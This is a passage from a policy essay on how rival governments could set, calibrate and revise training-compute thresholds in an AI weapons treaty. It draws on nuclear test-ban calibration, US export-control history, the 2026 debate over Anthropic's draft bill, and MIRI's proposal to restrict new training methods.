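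The hardest objection to the secrecy argument is that negotiators cannot choose a threshold sensibly without working out what capability a given amount of training compute yields, and for weapons, the evidence for that comes mainly from the secret tests.

### What the two sides have to agree on

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that calibration is a smaller problem than classification, partly because it comes up less often. If fifteen models a year needed a verdict on each of four kinds of weapon, a treaty based on capability would create sixty occasions for dispute every year, while a compute threshold would create one each time the parties revised it.

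The two governments also need to agree only on the number, not on the reasons for it. Each can run its tests in secret, work out the highest threshold it could accept, and bring that figure to the talks. If the treaty adopts the lower figure, neither has to accept a limit it considers too high. A low threshold also restricts a government's own developers, which gives it a reason not to overstate the danger. It would have no such reason if it could choose which of its rival's models to restrict. This restraint is weaker when one government's developers have better training methods and the other's have more chips. The first loses less from a low threshold, so it might ask for one lower than its tests justify.

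A government can reveal something about its secret test results just by proposing a new number. If state A has accepted 10^25 FLOP for years and then demands 10^24, state B can guess that A has found a dangerous ability in a model trained with about that much compute. Requiring every government to submit a figure on fixed dates, whether or not its view has changed, would make such a demand less conspicuous but would not hide it.

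Rough evidence may also be good enough. The proposed bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so tests that located the danger to within a factor of ten would narrow the choice considerably. Both sides already have access to several large models whose developers have published the weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. Each government could run its own secret tests on these models and report only the smallest model that worried it.

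Such a comparison can show that a threshold is too high, but not that it is low enough. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP helps people make weapons, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses a dangerous model. Even if that model is harmless, someone else may still be able to train a dangerous one with the same compute by using better data or more suitable post-training.

That leaves the safety margin. Let D be the compute that negotiators think a dangerous capability takes today, u the factor by which they might be wrong, g the yearly gain in efficiency, and t the number of years until the next revision. A threshold that remains safe until then is

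threshold = D / (u × g^t)

Suppose both sides accept 10^26 FLOP as the dangerous amount and allow for a tenfold error. The table uses three of the published estimates of the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Revision every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
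| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^20 |

The less often the parties calibrate the threshold, the larger its margin must be. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold meant to last five years would have to start at the amount of compute a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. To keep the number practical, the parties would have to revise it every year or two, and they would face the problem of the secret tests each time.

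The reply therefore answers part of the objection. Rivals could plausibly agree on a number without revealing their tests, and they would argue much less often than under a capability definition. But they could not show each other that the number was right, and a government that trusted only its own evidence would be accepting a compromise. How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires above the threshold. A threshold set ten times too low causes some unnecessary paperwork if states must notify each other of training runs, but it stops a great deal of harmless work if those runs are banned. Under a ban, a threshold set too high permits the models that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

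### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a calibration dispute over a treaty limit. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, they agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit was to apply from March 1976. Each side could detect the other's explosions with seismometers, but these measure the magnitude of a shock, so analysts had to convert magnitude into yield.

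The usual formula has the form

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. The hot, geologically active rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, stable rock that transmits it well. One widely used pair of formulas has a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With these values, an explosion of 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would estimate more than 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

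During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly reported that Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists replied that the government had not allowed enough for the difference in rock. The protocol to the 1974 treaty was meant to address this problem by having each side give the other the yields of two past explosions at each geologically distinct site. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off.

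In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. One method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield without relying on distant seismometers. The scientists could then compare that yield with the seismic signal. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol, which allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests and let the host block signals that might reveal how the weapon worked. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

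A similar experiment with AI might start with two models, one trained in each country, whose training compute both governments had checked. Each government would test both models for weapons capabilities, then share its conclusions but not its test questions. If the conclusions were far apart, the governments would at least know that the disagreement came from the tests and not from the FLOP count.

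The precedent is encouraging for joint measurement between rivals, but the American and Soviet scientists had an easier task. They already agreed what a kiloton was, whereas two governments that use different tests for weapons risks in AI models have no common unit for "help with a nerve agent". The negotiators of 1974 also did not have to find the yield at which a bomb becomes dangerous. They picked a limit both sides could accept and argued afterwards about how to measure it. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same, so scientists could keep using their calibration, but a calibration of compute against capability would start to go out of date as soon as somebody found a better training method.

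### The pressure to raise the number

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, because developers keep building larger ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the number would grow:

| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
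| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They projected the total computation used for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

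The database behind the forecast lists only notable models, so the true totals could be higher, particularly for models well below the frontier. Some of the models counted would fall outside the EU's law, for instance because their developers offer them only in China, but a treaty would cover them. It would also cover secret government models, which no public database lists. The trend matters more than the exact totals. Each year adds more models above 10^25 FLOP than the year before, so a testing institute would have to keep growing or spend less time on each model.

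Companies also press for higher thresholds, as a dispute in Washington in autumn 2026 showed. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Politico published the story on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

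Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can more easily afford to comply than small developers.

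The cost of training supports part of this. At MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, which many startups could raise. But in the policy framework on which it based the bill, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a developer would also need more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a company spokesperson says the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill includes both conditions, a startup could train a model above 10^25 FLOP and have no duties until its revenue or spending passed one of those limits.

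The framework also explains why the threshold might have to be lowered. It says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. Sacks and Anthropic therefore have different concerns. Sacks compares 10^25 FLOP with the size of the best current models, so the number looks more out of date every year. A weapons treaty has to compare it with the smallest model that could help someone make a weapon. That model is no less dangerous when other companies train larger ones, and better methods mean that training it takes less compute.

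Progress in chips and methods creates pressure both to raise a fixed threshold and to lower it. More developers can pass the threshold, and those who stay below it can do more. Companies above the threshold will lobby governments to raise it, while governments might learn of danger from developers below it only through their own secret tests.

### American limits on exporting computers

The United States has spent decades revising a numerical limit on computing. For much of the 1990s and early 2000s, it used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which computers needed an export licence. Rules announced in 1995 set the limits for a group of countries that included Russia and China at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Successive administrations raised the limits several times, and by 2002 there was a single limit for both of 190,000 MTOPS,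 95 times the 1995 limit for military buyers.

Officials raised the limits mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching them, and governments cannot control something that shops sell in large numbers. In 1999, Apple ran an advertisement that surrounded its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, with tanks and boasted that its speed had brought it under the export rules. But designing a nuclear weapon took no more computing power than before. American laboratories had designed much of the country's arsenal on computers slower than those that each increase freed from control, so the limit increasingly reflected what officials could control rather than what a weapons designer needed.

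The government also changed the unit. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a measure based on high-precision floating-point arithmetic, because MTOPS no longer suited the way manufacturers built fast computers. In October 2022 it set limits for AI chips based on both processing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped the test of connection speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls.

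One government could make all these changes alone, but two rivals would have to negotiate each one, and every redefinition would favour one side's companies. Officials repeatedly moved the number in the export rules in one direction, which suggests what happens when commercial pressure is the main influence. A treaty on weapons would probably need to move its number in the opposite direction.

Congress made the limits slower to raise. A 1997 law required the president to send Congress a report justifying any increase for the group of countries that included Russia and China, and then wait 180 days before it took effect. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. A treaty could use a similar delay for increases and let reductions take effect at once, so mistakes would more often leave the threshold too low than too high.

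### Automatic changes to the threshold

Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by writing the changes into the treaty from the start. The simplest rule is a scheduled reduction, for example by a factor of three each year to match the historical gain in efficiency. The parties would then argue about the rate once, and a government that wanted to stop a reduction would have to persuade the others.

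A schedule for lowering the threshold depends on a forecast of how fast efficiency will grow. If the threshold fell threefold a year, after five years it would be about 25 times stricter than necessary if efficiency had grown 1.57 times a year, and about 400 times too lenient if efficiency had grown tenfold a year. Lowering the threshold also brings smaller sites within the treaty's scope, where undeclared training is much harder for inspectors and satellites to detect. It also brings in models that already exist. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would fall to the size of DeepSeek-V3 after about a year, but anyone can already get a copy of that model, so a duty to keep it secure would have no effect.

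The opposite approach ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A testing institute could therefore plan its workload around about fifteen models a year, and small developers would rarely come near the threshold.

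But the rule drops models from the list even though they remain just as dangerous. The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold and a scheduled reduction. All three start at 10^26 FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10^27. Each year, efficiency triples and the largest run grows fourfold, the low end of the four- to fivefold growth that Kumar and Manning cite for the past decade. The last column shows how much compute would have been needed at the start to match the capability of a model trained at the year-four threshold.

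| Rule | Threshold after two years | Threshold after four years | Equivalent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
| Reduced threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^30 |

After only two years, the relative rule would let a developer train an undeclared model larger than any that existed when the treaty began. A state could also raise the threshold for everyone by training one enormous model. If it kept its largest run secret, the other parties would be using the wrong threshold. A relative rule does not suit a treaty about a fixed kind of harm, though it does suit a law meant to monitor leading companies, which is closer to what Sacks asked for.

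An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a forum post about the bill, explains that the second condition was meant to deal with better algorithms. The capability level stays fixed even as the compute needed to reach it falls. A treaty could do the same with public benchmarks, which rivals can share. Negotiators would choose a reference model once, and the treaty would cover any later model that matched it on those benchmarks, whatever its size.

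This would correct the threshold for general progress without a new calibration on secret tests. It would not help with a model that is ordinary overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. It would also make it possible again to cheat by submitting a weakened copy for the benchmarks, a problem that a simple FLOP count avoids.

### Giving the decision to a technical body

If negotiators do not trust any automatic rule, they can let someone change the number later. In comments on a draft report for California, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) recommended ways to keep such definitions current, such as a statement of the law's purpose, regular reviews, and a designated body with the expertise and information to make the updates. In the EU, that body is the Commission. Anthropic's framework would have a US government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year,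 with advice from industry, academics and others.

The leaked bill drew criticism partly because it left little room for later changes. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for independent evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override many state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of it.

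The bill's other threshold shows how easily lawmakers keep an old number. Under it, a court could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had taken this threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the threshold was always a compromise between people who wanted it lower and an industry that wanted it higher.

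A treaty would need an international body, and MIRI's draft has one. *Article IV* of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website lets a Technical Secretariat modify the training thresholds. The treaty's agency can also ask for copies of any model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, during training and at the end. The agency would therefore collect models whose size and training methods it knew, which is much of what a calibration needs. Neither government would have to rely on the other's account of the models.

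The agency would still lack a weapons test. It could write one from published science, but that test would miss whatever the governments know only from their own weapons programmes. If the governments gave it their secret tests instead, its staff, including nationals of both rivals, would have the tests as well as the models. LawAI's advice to give the updating body the information it needs is sound for a domestic agency, but the parties to a treaty between rivals want to withhold that information.

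As a compromise, the agency could publish estimates of efficiency gains, track how models of each size perform on open benchmarks, and propose a number. Each government would then check the proposal privately against its own tests and accept it or object, without giving reasons.

If any party can block a change by objecting, and the old number then stays in force, a state that benefits from a high threshold can keep it high while the danger grows. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. For technical changes to its lists of chemicals, a recommendation from the Executive Council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, though a single objection can still force a full debate. A compute treaty could combine this procedure with a scheduled reduction, so that the threshold falls unless the parties agree to stop it. A deadlock would then leave the treaty too strict,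 and the state with the most to lose from that would have a reason to negotiate or to withdraw.

### Holding training methods still

MIRI would try to stop the relation between compute and capability from changing, whereas every remedy so far accepts that it will. Its draft restricts research into better training methods, partly so that a given number of FLOP keeps producing roughly the same capability. Scaling laws assume constant methods and data, and MIRI thinks that if a halt stopped progress on both, "maybe we could make some solid predictions". The parties would then need to calibrate the threshold only once, as the American and Soviet governments did for their test sites.

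Inspectors would probably enforce the restriction by limiting the draft's list of approved methods to those that existed before the agreement and flagging anything newer. MIRI openly describes this as two gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. The other is that any illegal research after that will not make it possible to train one with 10^22 FLOP, the size below which nobody monitors runs.

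The second gamble shows how much verification the restriction would need, because research into methods uses far less compute than training a frontier model. Patel and Han's experiments on better methods and data used at most 10^19 FLOP each, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can perform in about seven hours. Inspectors could account for every large cluster in a country and still miss this work. Some of it needs no AI chips, only a few people with a good idea or a better way of selecting text. MIRI itself warns that the restriction would be even harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread.

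A state that broke the restriction would also gain more than one that broke only the compute limit. Suppose its researchers secretly found a method a hundred times more efficient. It could then use declared chips to train a model with 10^22 FLOP that was as capable as one trained with 10^24. A rival that checked all of this computation would find that it complied with the threshold. The restriction therefore keeps the threshold meaningful only if governments can verify what researchers know, which is harder than verifying how much computation they used.

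The list of approved methods also raises a secrecy problem, though over commercial secrets rather than weapons. Inspectors can approve a method only if they know what it is, and leading developers keep many of theirs private. A company whose best training method was unpublished would have to reveal it to inspectors from a rival state or stop using it in monitored runs.
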